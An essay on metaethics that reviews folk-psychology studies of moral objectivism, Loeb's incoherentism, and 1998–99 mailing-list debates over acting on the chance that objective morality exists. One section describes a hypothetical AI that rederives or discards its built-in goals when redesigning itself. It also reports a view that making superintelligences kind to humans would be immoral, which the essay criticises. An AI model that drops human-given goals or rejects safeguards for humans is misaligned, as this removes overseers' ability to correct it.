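If "ought" expresses a concept that people share, "objectively" is less mysterious than it seemed to Finney. It adds that what people ought to do doesn't depend on anyone's opinions or feelings, and Finney understood that kind of independence. His doubt would then be about "ought" itself. Williams could still object that an "ought" with no connection to desires is like five o'clock on the Sun. Chalmers's view also falls short of what realists want because, as he points out, an expressivist can treat moral concepts as bedrock and deny that they stand for any property. Some subjectivists will reject even his view, and say that people who agree about all the non-moral facts but still disagree about morality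 are arguing only about words.

When the parties to a dispute bar a word and can no longer state any disagreement, Chalmers says they need another way to tell whether the dispute is verbal or bedrock. Finney's suspicion adds a third possibility, that neither side meant anything definite. Two people arguing about whether there is a blick under the mat can't restate their claims without the word "blick" because the claims had no content. Someone with a primitive concept, of the kind Moore and Parfit believed in, can't restate hers because there are no more basic words. Corbin's brick wall would feel the same to him in both cases. To tell which case he faced, he would have had to stop asking people for other words and look at how they used the ones they had.

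## What ordinary speakers mean by objective moral claims

Corbin and Yudkowsky had no data on how people use moral words, but both relied on claims about it. Corbin thought that people who call an act morally wrong mean something beyond their own disapproval, such as that God is on their side. Yudkowsky listed the objective way people talk about morality among the things an account of morality has to deal with. Mackie needed a similar assumption for his error theory, since people can't be in error about objective values unless they believe in them. Psychologists have since tried to find out whether people hold that belief.

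### Students and a stranger who disagrees

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, studied whether people treat morality as objective by looking at how they react to someone who disagrees with them. They didn't ask people directly because the question could be understood in too many ways. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and matters of taste. They rated how far they agreed with each one and marked it as true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenter then picked five statements the student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and said that somebody else had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be the one mistaken.

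An answer scored 3, or "fully objective", if the student called the statement true (or false) and thought that one of the two people was mistaken. It scored 1 if the student called the statement an opinion and thought that neither person had to be mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2. Facts averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. The students treated the claim that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad more like a fact of geography than like the claim that Frank Sinatra is better than Michael Bolton.

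In the second experiment, 76 people, nearly all of them Princeton undergraduates, said whether each statement could have a correct answer, instead of choosing between truth and opinion. Of the 152 responses about ethics, 107 (70 per cent) were fully objective, compared with 50 out of 100 in the first experiment. The 70 per cent is a share of responses, though later writers often quote it as a share of people. The experimenter had also chosen statements on which each participant already had a firm view. When participants judged all eight ethical statements, 83 per cent thought there could be a correct answer about the bank robbery, but only 22 per cent thought so about abortion and 17 per cent about assisted death. Only 9 of the 76 gave the same answer for all eight.

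Corbin's guess about God was partly right. Across the two experiments, 12 participants based their morality on a divine being and either believed that nothing could be right or wrong without God or were unsure. They averaged 2.95 on ethical statements, close to the maximum. But the 84 who did not base their morality on God still averaged 2.43, far above the scores for taste, so religion can't explain most of the objective manner that Yudkowsky noticed.

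### The Mamilons and the Pentars

Other early studies had similar results. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues (2004) asked children about two girls who disagree over whether it is okay to hit and kick other children. All the five- and seven-year-olds, and 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds, said that only one girl could be right.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that people answer this way only when thinking about people like themselves. Londoners will say that anyone who calls January a summer month is mistaken, until they learn the speaker lives in Sydney. To test this, the researchers gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two stories. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan stabs a passer-by to try out a new knife.

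Each student imagined that a classmate thought these acts wrong and that someone else thought them permissible. For some students, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others it was a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial who has no interest in love or friendship and mainly wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

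Students in Singapore showed the same pattern, as did 61 students in South Carolina who considered Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar side by side. The South Carolina result suggests that people are content to answer differently in the three cases. Students at Duke University were less relativist about facts than about morals. They mostly agreed (5.5) that somebody must be wrong when a Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, but tended to disagree (3.3) when the Mamilon saw nothing wrong with acts such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday.

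Students who allowed that a Pentar could be right about killing a child may have been relativists, or they may have doubted that a Pentar understands what it is to kill a child. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) changed the design in *Folk moral objectivism*, in one study by varying the alien's capacity to understand the harmful act, and found high rates of objectivism. The students may also have suspected that a Pentar means something different by "permissible", such as "no threat to the supply of pentagons". Yudkowsky took a similar view of the Babyeaters in his exchange with Roko and denied that it made him a relativist.

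Most participants in these studies were American students, but *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2015) reported very similar patterns among Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants. People's answers depended partly on their age, how strongly they felt about an issue, and how much their society agreed about it. The influence of social agreement is odd, since an objective moral truth would hold whether or not anyone agreed with it.

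### Relativists who say that somebody must be wrong

A cultural relativist thinks an act is wrong if most people in her culture think it is. She will therefore say there is a correct answer about bank robbery, and a neighbour who approves of it is mistaken. She would have counted as fully objective in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) designed a series of questions to tell relativists like her apart from realists.

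Participants first considered two people from the same culture who disagreed about whether something was morally bad. They could answer that one person was right, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that neither was right or wrong. Anyone who answered that one person was right then saw a second version, in which the two people came from different cultures and each agreed with the majority in their own culture. Participants who now said both were right counted as cultural relativists. The rest saw a third version, in which God had given the two people different commands. Only those who still said one person was right counted as secular realists.

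Participants answered these questions about morality in general and about up to ten particular claims, such as that men who violently punish their children are cruel. They also chose among written statements of the rival theories, and among comparisons of morality to things such as science, religion, convention and taste. Before starting, they took a short lesson, with test questions, on the difference between judging an act wrong and making a claim about the nature of morality.

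Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 people from the College of Charleston and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded 55 for reasons such as rushing or copying answers from Wikipedia. The remaining 117 gave anti-realist answers 77 per cent of the time about morality in general and almost 90 per cent of the time about particular claims. These results threaten an argument made by realists such as David McNaughton, who held that things are presumably as people experience them, and that people experience moral value as independent of their feelings. If most people don't experience it that way, the presumption may favour anti-realism instead.

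These percentages are hard to take at face value. Several of the questions offered four anti-realist options and two realist ones, so a person who chose at random would give an anti-realist answer two times in three. Pölzler and Wright acknowledged the imbalance but replied that their disagreement questions gave sensible results for science and for matters of taste. The same 117 people also answered very differently when the wording changed. In the question about a disagreement over morality in general, 47 per cent answered that both people are right because individuals' beliefs determine moral truth. Only 7 per cent chose that view from the list of theories, where the wording made clear that an act would not be wrong if you didn't believe it was.

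*Moral progress, knowledge and error* reports a similar lack of realism. Participants saw progress, knowledge and error as less objective in morality than in science, and as little or no more objective than in social convention and personal preference. The same was true of a sample of philosophers and philosophy students, which is surprising because most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured moral realism.

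### What participants thought the question was

Some of these conflicts may come from misunderstanding. Goodwin and Darley asked students why they thought the other person disagreed with them, and discarded 7 of 102 responses because the student hadn't imagined a genuine moral disagreement. Bush and Moss (2020) re-examined 100 of these explanations in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*. By their count, only 41 per cent clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, while 44 per cent attributed it to something else and 15 per cent were unclear. One student supposed that a person who defended robbing a bank must be thinking of extreme circumstances. Such a disagreement is not evidence about whether morality is objective, because two people with different robberies in mind can both be right on any view.

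Other people seem to take "Could both be correct?" as a question about what anyone knows. When researchers described two people who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, 45 per cent of Americans said that both could be correct. A later study found similar figures in Poland (48 per cent) and in China and Ecuador (53 per cent each). These respondents probably meant that either person might turn out to be right, not that the truth about what Caesar drank is relative. Similarly, a child in Wainryb's study said that two people who disagreed over why a dog had left its food could both be right "because there's no way to know for sure".

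People can misunderstand direct questions too. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans to say in their own words what it means to call moral truth objective. Bush thought three answers referred to independence from what people think, and Moss thought none did. Twenty-three people gave nearly the opposite meaning, such as that everyone has different views about what is moral. Others took "objective" to mean unbiased, which is a valid sense of the word but not the one researchers were asking about.

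Bush and Moss applied a strict standard. For example, they classed as unclear the explanation that the other person had "clearly misplaced his or her conscience", although a believer in moral facts might well say that. People can also use a concept they can't put into words, as most English speakers do with "because". But even if one counts every unclear explanation as a correct reading, only 56 per cent fit the question Goodwin and Darley meant to ask.

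This makes the early figures very difficult to interpret. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, about half the responses on ethics were fully objective, and about 41 per cent of the explanations clearly showed the intended reading. Those totals are compatible with all of the students who understood the question being objectivists, or none of them. The mistakes can bias the figures in either direction, so nobody can correct for them by assuming just one. Students who imagine special circumstances, or who answer a question about what anyone knows, may look like relativists when they aren't. Cultural relativists may look like objectivists, and so may students who say "surely mistaken" only to condemn the other person. Repeating the experiment with more people would give a more precise figure for the same mixture of answers.

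Pölzler and Wright's lesson probably reduced such misunderstandings. But Bush and Moss point out that teaching participants philosophy changes what a study measures. The study may show what people think after some training, which can differ from what they meant by their words before it.

Answers can also depend on the impression people want to make. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), researchers asked participants to answer in whatever way would most impress a person who agreed or disagreed with them, and participants' stated views about objectivity shifted accordingly. Only telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. So people expect objectivist and relativist answers to please different audiences, but it is less clear how much this influences their answers when they haven't been asked to please anyone.

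### Loeb's incoherentism

Suppose better studies confirmed that people use moral words in conflicting ways. The American philosopher Don Loeb argued in *Moral Incoherentism* (2008) that moral words might then refer to nothing. According to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's commentary, *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014), Loeb holds that the choice between the standard theories turns crucially on research into what ordinary people think and say, and that philosophers have overlooked the possibility that their moral talk is incoherent. The argument runs roughly:

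1. What moral words refer to, if anything, depends on what ordinary speakers use them to say.
2. Ordinary speakers use them to claim facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and also in ways that rule such facts out.
3. Both uses are central, so nobody can dismiss one of them as a slip.
4. Nothing could fit both uses.
5. So moral words refer to nothing.

Loeb's argument implies that moral words have no consistent meaning because they have too much content, and the parts don't fit together. A club would have a similar problem if one rule required the treasurer to be a founding member and another required the treasurer to have joined within the past year. Ten years after the club began, nobody could be the treasurer, however often members used the title. Mackie, by contrast, thought that moral claims have a consistent meaning and are false. Finney suspected that "objective morality" had too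 little content.

The existing studies don't establish the second premise. Most people treat some moral questions as having correct answers and others as matters of opinion, but that is consistent, just as a librarian may think there is a fact about which of two novels is longer but not about which is funnier. Loeb needs people to make conflicting claims about the same act. The closest evidence comes from students who thought that somebody must be wrong when Sam approved of the stabbing, but not when a Pentar did. Yet a consistent relativist could give both answers, because Sam shares the classmate's culture and the Pentar doesn't. And if Bush and Moss are right, many participants weren't expressing any view about objectivity, so their answers can't show that they hold conflicting views about it.

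Conflicting uses might also belong to separate parts of moral talk. In *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error*, Michael Gill uses the term "variability thesis" for the claim that some elements of ordinary moral language state facts and others don't. He sees more coherence in that language than Loeb does. If the club had two branches, each with one of the rules, it could have two treasurers. But members of different branches who argued about whether the treasurer is honest might then be talking about different people. Critics object that the same problem arises if ordinary speakers have several concepts of morality. Van Gorkum (2020), in *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement*, replies that this view leaves more room for genuine disagreement than they think.

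### Using a word without a theory of it

Loeb's first premise is doubtful if "what speakers use words to say" includes their theories about those words. Suppose some people in a village believe that stars are holes in the sky and others believe that they are lamps. A survey would find two incompatible ideas of what a star is. But when any of the villagers points up and says "that star is bright", they are talking about a star, and they use the word competently because they all apply it to the same lights.

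A defender of this reply has to say what moral words refer to, as the villagers' word refers to the lights. Boyd proposed the cluster of things that meet human needs, but Moral Twin Earth is a serious problem for that proposal. Still, a survey of people's theories can't show that moral words refer to nothing, just as a survey of the villagers couldn't show that there are no stars.

Speakers also let experts settle what their words refer to. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge (1979), a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. He had a false idea of arthritis, but he was talking about arthritis all along. If moral words worked like this, confusion among ordinary speakers wouldn't matter as long as the experts were not confused. But Finlay pointed out that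 speakers have no agreed experts on goodness.

A better theory might fix the reference of moral words even without recognised experts. Scientists once defined atoms as indivisible, and when physicists split them, everyone kept the word and dropped the definition. Joyce and Finlay disagree about whether people could likewise go on calling acts wrong after they stopped believing in morality's special authority. A well-designed study could help to answer that by looking at when people go on using the word "wrong", as Finlay did with Fred West's crimes, instead of asking them for a theory of it.

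Evidence about usage matters most when somebody claims to describe what everyone means, as Joyce does. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), one commenter argued that if ordinary people understand their own words, it makes sense to study their judgments to find out what those words mean. But a philosopher can also stipulate a meaning and ask whether anything fits it, as Fabulich did when he defined an objective moral code for Finney. Mathematicians use "group" for a set with a certain kind of operation on it, and a survey of what the public means by "group" couldn't show whether that definition is consistent. If most people use "objective" in another sense, Fabulich chose a misleading word, but his definition could still be coherent.

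## Acting on the chance that objective morality exists

On 12 January 1999, shortly before Finney described his circle, Yudkowsky told Ganong that he didn't necessarily believe in objective morality, but that his best course was to act as if it existed. He compared this with logic, which he couldn't prove valid but used because he had nothing better to reason with. This argument gave Finney's question practical importance, because people can act on a small chance that "objective morality exists" is true only if the sentence means something.

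### From a blank slate to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky (1998) had set out the argument on 3 December, when Alejandro Dubrovsky, another list member, asked what reasoning led him to seek the singularity. It starts with someone who has no goals at all:

1. Either at least one goal has value or no goal has any, and nobody knows how likely each is.
2. If no goal has value, every option is worth zero, so this possibility can't make one option better than another. You can therefore choose as if some goal certainly has value, though you don't know which.
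3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out which goals have value, and it will try to act on what it finds.
4. So creating a superintelligence is worth doing.

To illustrate the second step with invented figures, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something has objective value, and that building a superintelligence is worth 100 if so and 0 otherwise. Building it scores 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = +1, and doing nothing scores 0. If the chance were one in a million, building it would score only +0.0001, but that is still more than 0. Greater doubt lowers the score without changing the ranking, as long as both options score 0 if nothing has objective value.

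The figure of 100 needs a defence, because if you know only that some unknown goal has value, any action seems as likely to hinder it as to help it. Dubrovsky asked how Yudkowsky could assume that the meaning of life would be good. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that in either case it would be good for a superintelligence to find out and act accordingly, so the argument depends heavily on the third step.

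Bostrom (1998) doubted that step. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent being should recognise good and bad, but pointed out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the superintelligence pursues what is good and a 60 per cent chance that it does equal harm, building it is worth −20 instead of 100, and the original calculation comes to −0.2.

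Yudkowsky added two assumptions, which he later expanded into the three rules of Externalism. The first was that moral questions have answers independent of opinion, and he had a separate justification for acting on it. If there were no such answers, he could do whatever he wanted without being wrong, and he wanted to behave as if there were. This works for Yudkowsky, but it gives people who want something else no reason to do the same.

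### An AI with an interim goal

The same reasoning was meant to work in an AI, which would start with every goal's value at zero, infer that some unknown goal might have value, and adopt the search for that goal as an interim goal. Bostrom replied "What?!?" when Yudkowsky told him in February 1999 that the right kind of formal goal system would produce goals this way whatever goals it started with.

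Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, explained two days later why he thought such a machine would be safer. He imagined two AIs that differ in one respect. The one he assigned to Bostrom has a built-in goal of maximising joy, with no justification. His own has an interim goal and a belief that pleasure is more likely than pain to correspond to the unknown good. At first they make practically the same choices. When they redesign themselves, Yudkowsky's AI can work out its goal again from its reasons, but Bostrom's may decide that its unexplained goal is left over from bad programming and drop it.

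This assumes that an AI will want a justification for its goals. The interim goal also relies on an assumption, because an unknown goal can't rank any options until the AI has some belief about what would serve it. To make the comparison fair, Yudkowsky used a belief about pleasure here, but his actual design used one about the usefulness of superintelligence. The two beliefs would lead to different behaviour, so although the machine starts with no goals, its choices depend on which belief its builders supply.

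### Value for one agent only

The first step of the argument leaves out the possibility that a goal has value only for the person who holds it. Dubrovsky (1998) noticed this at once, writing that even if the right answers depend on the observer, a morality still applies to you and you can still be in the wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this, but he saw no such possibility that was both comparably plausible and a strong reason against the singularity.

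Fabulich supplied one. He had already objected in December that people's own interests give them a direction even without an objective morality, and he used "interests" so broadly that Mother Teresa was pursuing hers. In March 1999, Fabulich imagined an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. If value is agent-relative, the AI may be correct to count this as a gain and Fabulich correct to count it as a loss. He would then be right not to support building it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that he gives agent-relative value a 50 per cent chance and expects to lose 10 if it is real:

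| Possibility | Chance | Worth of building the AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective value | 1% | +100 | +1 |
| Value for Fabulich only | 50% | −10 | −5 |
| No value | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −4 |

The no-value case still adds nothing to the total, but the probabilities of the other two cases now matter. With the other figures unchanged, the total is positive only if the chance of agent-relative value is below 10 per cent.

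Yudkowsky replied the same morning, saying he had separated interim goals from objective morality. In his view, the AI needed to assume only that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This assumption lets the AI make choices whichever kind of value exists, but it doesn't give Fabulich a reason to want the AI.

Yudkowsky could make a stronger case by arguing that the singularity was in Fabulich's interest, which would turn the −10 into a gain. In a message that den Otter, another list member, quoted on 25 March, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most and said that humanity needed some kind of transhuman intelligence soon. He wrote that the altruistic argument was only a supplement to this practical one. But den Otter would rather have had no singularity than one that left him at the mercy of "posthuman Gods". He proposed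 waiting out the danger on Mars. He thought that trying to stay alive was always a good decision, and said he would ignore objective morality if it required him to die.

The table also puts objective value and value for Fabulich on the same scale, though nobody has said how to compare their units. If the objective gain were 1,000 instead of 100, the total would be +5. In January Yudkowsky had in effect avoided the comparison by giving priority to whatever followed from assuming an objective answer. He dismissed subjective preferences as evolution "pulling my strings". Giving them no weight restores the original sum, but only for someone willing to disregard everything he happens to care about.

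Scott Badger was not willing to act on the chance that objective morality exists. He wrote that he couldn't rule out that God lives in a ranch-style house on his side of town, but he wasn't going to start knocking on doors to check. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Badger should have knocked if nothing else he could do that day had any value. But he had other things he wanted to do, so it was reasonable to stay at home.

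### Moral truths that people may already know

Bostrom disputed the assumption that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He argued that people may lack certainty and detail, but any simple moral truths they do know constrain how they should pursue the singularity. His example was waiting a year to improve everyone's chances of survival.

Yudkowsky conceded that his argument would fail if the assumption were false. He wrote that his logic would go "out the window" if somebody picked up a radio message from space containing the meaning of life. But he thought people had only probabilities, and even those made him cautious. He would not grossly violate ordinary morality to bring about the singularity, because any being short of superintelligence has to cooperate with others.

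Bostrom replied that by "know" he didn't mean complete certainty, and that his argument worked equally well with probabilities. Yudkowsky (1998) took this to mean that they basically agreed, but they didn't. Suppose a year's delay raises everyone's chance of surviving from 50 to 90 per cent but lowers the chance that a singularity ever happens by one percentage point. If you are 90 per cent sure that survival matters, and you value it at 10 and the singularity at 100, delay gains 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 and loses 0.01 × 100 = 1, so waiting is better. But Yudkowsky had said he didn't morally care when the singularity happened, as long as it came within a thousand years or so. If only the chance of its happening counts, waiting is worse, even if you are just as uncertain as Bostrom.

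His other reason for haste was the factual claim that the longer the singularity took, the more likely humanity was to destroy itself first. If a year's delay lost four percentage points instead of one, the loss would outweigh the gain of 3.6 points, and Bostrom's own way of calculating would favour going ahead. Bostrom accepted that this was a valid consideration, but answered that a year or two might allow people to make superintelligences more likely to be moral and kind to humans by adjusting their goals.

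Yudkowsky also argued that if survival really is good, superintelligences will see this and act on it, so people can leave the matter to them. But people have to choose when to launch the first superintelligence without one to consult, and it may be unable to undo the harm from a hasty launch.

Yudkowsky (1998) rejected building particular values into an AI. He wrote that it should look for correct answers instead, because errors in a fixed set of values might grow as the AI developed. A badly drawn definition of "human", for instance, might keep people alive and bored for ever. This is a serious warning about specifying goals, but he went on to say that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "with a much higher certainty of evil". Two days earlier he had said only that torture for fun was, with at least 90 per cent probability,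 not right. Someone who claims that nobody knows what morality requires can't be so sure that this precaution is evil.

### Whether an empty phrase can have a probability

Disbelieving in objective morality isn't enough to refute the original calculation. If Broderick accepted a one-in-a-million chance that he was wrong about it, and agreed that nothing else had value, Yudkowsky's ranking would follow.

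Finney's suspicion is a more serious problem for the argument. The 1 per cent has to be the probability that something is the case, and "a 1 per cent chance of a blick" isn't a probability of anything, because "blick" has no meaning. If "objective morality" is also meaningless, the sum has no first term and the argument can't begin.

Yudkowsky had asked Dubrovsky whether he would at least agree that the claim about objective answers was either true or false. Someone who thinks the phrase is meaningless will say no. Yudkowsky's own standard partly supports that answer. He said the key requirement for rational debate was "some method of disproof", and he admitted that same week that no experiment could test the value of a choice.

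Yudkowsky had tried to explain what the claim meant. He said a real answer to a moral question would be a theorem, a law of nature or a physical object that corresponds to people's goals so well that it would be perverse not to treat those goals as imperfect approximations of it. This at least describes something to look for, but people's goals conflict, and he didn't say which ones the answer had to match or how closely.

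A defender of the argument can reply that people may be uncertain whether the phrase has content. Suppose you come to a door with marks on it that might be a warning in a language you can't read, or might be decoration. You can sensibly think there is a 10 per cent chance that they are a warning, because that is a claim about the marks, and you can stay out for that reason. Finney had asked whether "objective morality" had any meaning, without declaring that it had none. He could have put the chance that the phrase has content at 10 per cent and, if it does, the chance that an objective morality exists at 10 per cent too. Multiplying the two gives 1 per cent, as in the original calculation.

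This reply justifies the 1 per cent chance but not the 100 units of value. You avoid the door because you know what danger is and why it would be bad to meet it. Someone who doesn't understand "objective value" can't say what it would be for an option to have 100 units of it, only that if the phrase means something, the option may have a lot of it. But "blick" might also have a meaning that nobody has worked out, and it might be enormously important to make blicks, or to prevent them. People can invent endless possibilities like this, both for and against an action, so such possibilities give no guidance.

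After his 2008 posts on metaethics, Yudkowsky called his early view of morality an embarrassing error, a mysterious answer to a mysterious question. He recalled asking himself whether life had any meaning, answering that he didn't know, and feeling pleased that he had admitted it. But he had then reasoned from this ignorance as though he understood the question.

### Ross, MacAskill and Gloor

Philosophers later examined the same step without involving a superintelligence. In *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*, Jacob Ross (2006) distinguished believing a moral theory from accepting it as a guide to decisions. If all options are equally good, or if nothing has value, there is no reason to choose one over another. Ross argued that people can therefore set such views aside when deciding what to do, even if they think one of them is very probably true.

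His version doesn't need an unknown goal. A woman who gives a 95 per cent chance to nihilism, the view that nothing has value, and a 5 per cent chance to utilitarianism already knows what utilitarianism recommends, so she can act on it without building a machine to find out. But Fabulich's objection still applies if she also gives some chance to agent-relative value, because on that view her options aren't equally good for her.

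In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, William MacAskill (2013) objected to assigning an option a value of zero if nothing has value, because zero is itself a value on a scale. If one student scores 80 in an exam and another scores zero, their average is 40. But if the second student was ill that day and has no mark, you can't calculate their average until somebody decides how to treat the missing mark. Similarly, neither 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (no value) nor 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (no value) has an answer, so even a slight doubt about whether anything has value leaves the whole calculation undefined.

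The obvious remedy is to leave nihilism out. MacAskill argued that the principle Ross used to do this conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality. A rule for ignoring theories that don't rank the options can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose you compare options in pairs, and each time ignore every theory that doesn't rank that pair. If one theory ranks only A above B, another only B above C, and a third only C above A, you will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A defender of Ross could avoid this circle by ignoring only theories that rank nothing at all, and most people would agree that a slight chance that nothing matters is no reason to hesitate before pulling a child out of a pond. But the defender would still need an argument for treating theories that rank nothing differently from theories that rank only some options.

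MacAskill's problem also affects the reply about uncertain meaning. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that "objective value" is an empty phrase. If it is empty, it makes no sense to assign the option any objective value, even zero.

Gloor's case against wagering on irreducible normativity is closer to Fabulich's. He thinks the concept is probably meaningless, and that people who reject it needn't conclude that nothing matters, because they still have their own goals and ideals. A woman who has spent her life trying to reduce suffering would give something up if she staked everything on a 1 per cent chance of irreducible moral facts. The wager "(mostly)" fails, as the title of his essay puts it, but it keeps some force for a person who would care about nothing if there were no such facts. For anyone else, it makes a difference only where those facts would conflict with their own ideals.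 The woman trying to reduce suffering doesn't need a wager to oppose needless agony. Where the facts and her ideals conflict, she would have to sacrifice something she cares about for facts whose content nobody can specify, and which might require something as arbitrary as clapping three times every Friday.

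## Testing the proposed definitions

Nobody can decide whether to make a sacrifice for objective morality without knowing what that morality would require. Members of the lists offered several definitions, and philosophers offered more, but they rarely said how to recognise a good one. Their complaints about one another's definitions suggest five tests.

### Five tests

A definition of "objectively right" succeeds if:

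1. it uses no moral words;
2. it separates a case where an act is right from a case where it isn't;
3. its verdict doesn't change when people change their opinions about the act;
4. it selects one ranking of actions from the many possible ones;
5. a person who accepts its verdict has learned something that bears on what to do.

The ban on moral words comes from Finney's circle. A definition that contains "good" or "should" helps only people who already understand those words.

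A definition has to apply to some acts and not others, because you learn nothing about an act from a description that fits every act. This requirement is weaker than the verification principle. You only have to describe two acts and say which one the word applies to, without deducing an observation.

In this debate, "objectively right" means right regardless of anyone's opinion. Crocker had suggested basing some moral rules on outcomes that nearly everyone agrees are bad, and Corbin replied enthusiastically that people can write near-unanimous agreements into law. That may be a good way to make laws, but if agreement makes an outcome bad, the outcome would stop being bad once enough people changed their minds.

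Finney's infinitely many programs are the reason for requiring a single ranking, and deriving a system from axioms doesn't meet this requirement. In a November 2002 message to the "Absolute Right and Wrong" thread, Charles Hixson compared the Renaissance idea of rights with Euclidean geometry, where a whole system is derived from a few axioms. Hixson also allowed for rival systems, such as the ethics of communism and capitalism. Both could be perfectly logical, and someone would still have to choose between them.

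A definition of morality has to say what to do, because people want a morality to help them decide. *Why there is no objective morality* (2013) argues that after working out all the consequences of an action, you still have to add a standard that makes them right or wrong. A definition passes this test if people can use it to decide without adding anything.

This test is the most disputable of the five. "That mushroom is poisonous" bears on what to do only if you want to stay alive or keep somebody else alive. Parfit wanted moral facts to count regardless of what a person wants, and Williams doubted that this made sense. It would be unfair to fail a definition merely because it does no better than "poisonous", so a definition that passes only if people have certain concerns should get a conditional pass.

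Yudkowsky suggested a way to check whether such tests are too strict. In October 1997 he wrote that you can usually find the flaw in an attack on "objective morality" by replacing "morality" with "reality". Since "real" is also hard to define without going in a circle, a definition that breaks the ban on moral words isn't necessarily empty.

### Ames's scale of rightness

In the message that prompted Ames to write to SL4, Yudkowsky had joked that people could try to create an objective fact for their moral intuitions to refer to, though this might require "Type IV godhood". Ames thought they could manage without it. He gave every action a score for "Rightness" between 0, "the worst kind of Wrong", and 1, "the best kind of Right". The score depends on how the action changes the complexity of the situation:

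R = (A × chosen + A × min) / (A × max − A × min)

"Chosen" is the change in complexity that the chosen action causes. "Min" and "max" are the smallest and largest changes that any available action would cause. A is the person's ability to assess rightness, which Ames defined as knowledge of the situation multiplied by intelligence.

Since A multiplies every term, it cancels, provided it isn't zero:

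R = (chosen + min) / (max − min)

Suppose the available actions would raise complexity by anything from 2 to 10. The action that raises it least scores (2 + 2) / 8 = 0.5, and the action that raises it most scores (10 + 2) / 8 = 1.5. An action exactly halfway between them scores 1, which is supposed to be the score for the most right action. The scores run from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of from 0 to 1.

Changing the plus sign in the numerator to a minus sign fixes this. The three actions then score 0, 1 and 0.5, as Ames intended. He may have been thinking of "min" as the size of a loss, so that destroying 2 units of complexity gives a "min" of 2. The plus sign in the numerator would then be correct, but the denominator would also need a plus sign.

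The cancellation fits Ames's view that opinions have no bearing on rightness, since it means the intelligence of the person acting has no bearing on it either. But he also wanted intelligence to affect how much of the scale a person can see, and he gave the limits of what a person can know as A × min and A × max. With the same figures, someone whose A is 1 can see from 2 to 10, and someone whose A is 3 can see from 6 to 30. Neither range lies between 0 and 1, and the more able person cannot see the bottom of the scale.

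The repaired score also depends on what else a person could have done. An action that raises complexity by 6 scores 0.5 if the available actions raise it by between 2 and 10. If the person could also have lowered complexity by 10, the same action scores (6 + 10) / 20 = 0.8. A doctor who gives mediocre treatment would therefore score higher if she could also have burned down the hospital. But the order of the actions stays the same, so this affects Ames's claim to have an absolute scale more than it affects his ranking.

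Ames's definition of complexity is a bigger obstacle to a single ranking. It joins four parts with "AND": the amount of information, the number of levels of content, the variety of that content, and the ability to increase complexity. He gave a granite rock zero for the last part, so presumably Michelangelo's marble *David* also gets zero. Smashing the statue would then destroy no complexity if "AND" means multiplying the four figures, but a good deal if it means adding them. Ames didn't say which he meant or how much each part should count, so his definition allows many rankings.

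### Why complexity should be right

If someone settled those details, the scale would give clear answers without using moral terms. But they would still need a reason to treat complexity as what matters.

Suppose a composer has constant headaches, and her doctor has a drug that would cure them but make her music simpler. If treating her would raise the complexity of the situation by 2 and leaving her in pain would raise it by 10, treatment scores 0 and refusal scores 1, even if she begs for the drug and would happily write simpler music.

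Ames could answer that pain usually makes people less inventive, so his scale will nearly always favour relieving it. That is probably true, but the doctor should treat the composer because her head hurts, and on Ames's scale the headache counts only through its effect on things like her music. He could instead accept the verdict and say that ordinary intuitions are mistaken, as Yudkowsky had been prepared to do in 1997. He would then have to explain why complexity is a better guide than simplicity, since subtracting every score from 1 gives an equally precise scale on which the simplest outcome is best.

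The message Ames was answering has the same gap. Yudkowsky argued in it that the events leading up to a murder inherit its undesirability, and in *The Meaning of Right* he later called rightness "contagious backward in time". Ames's scale also does this, since it scores actions by their effects. But something must first be right or wrong for some reason other than its effects, and Ames started with complexity without giving such a reason.

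He did suggest that an AI could test his theory by choosing a definition of right and wrong and seeing how usefully it describes reality, and that people could do the same. He asked whether his scale matches what people around the world call right, and admitted that nobody had done the "homework" of finding out. Even a perfect match would not explain why two phrases that always apply together still seem different, which Yudkowsky had asked Corbin two days earlier. The composer example shows what the difference would be here, because people can imagine rightness and complexity occurring separately even if they never do.

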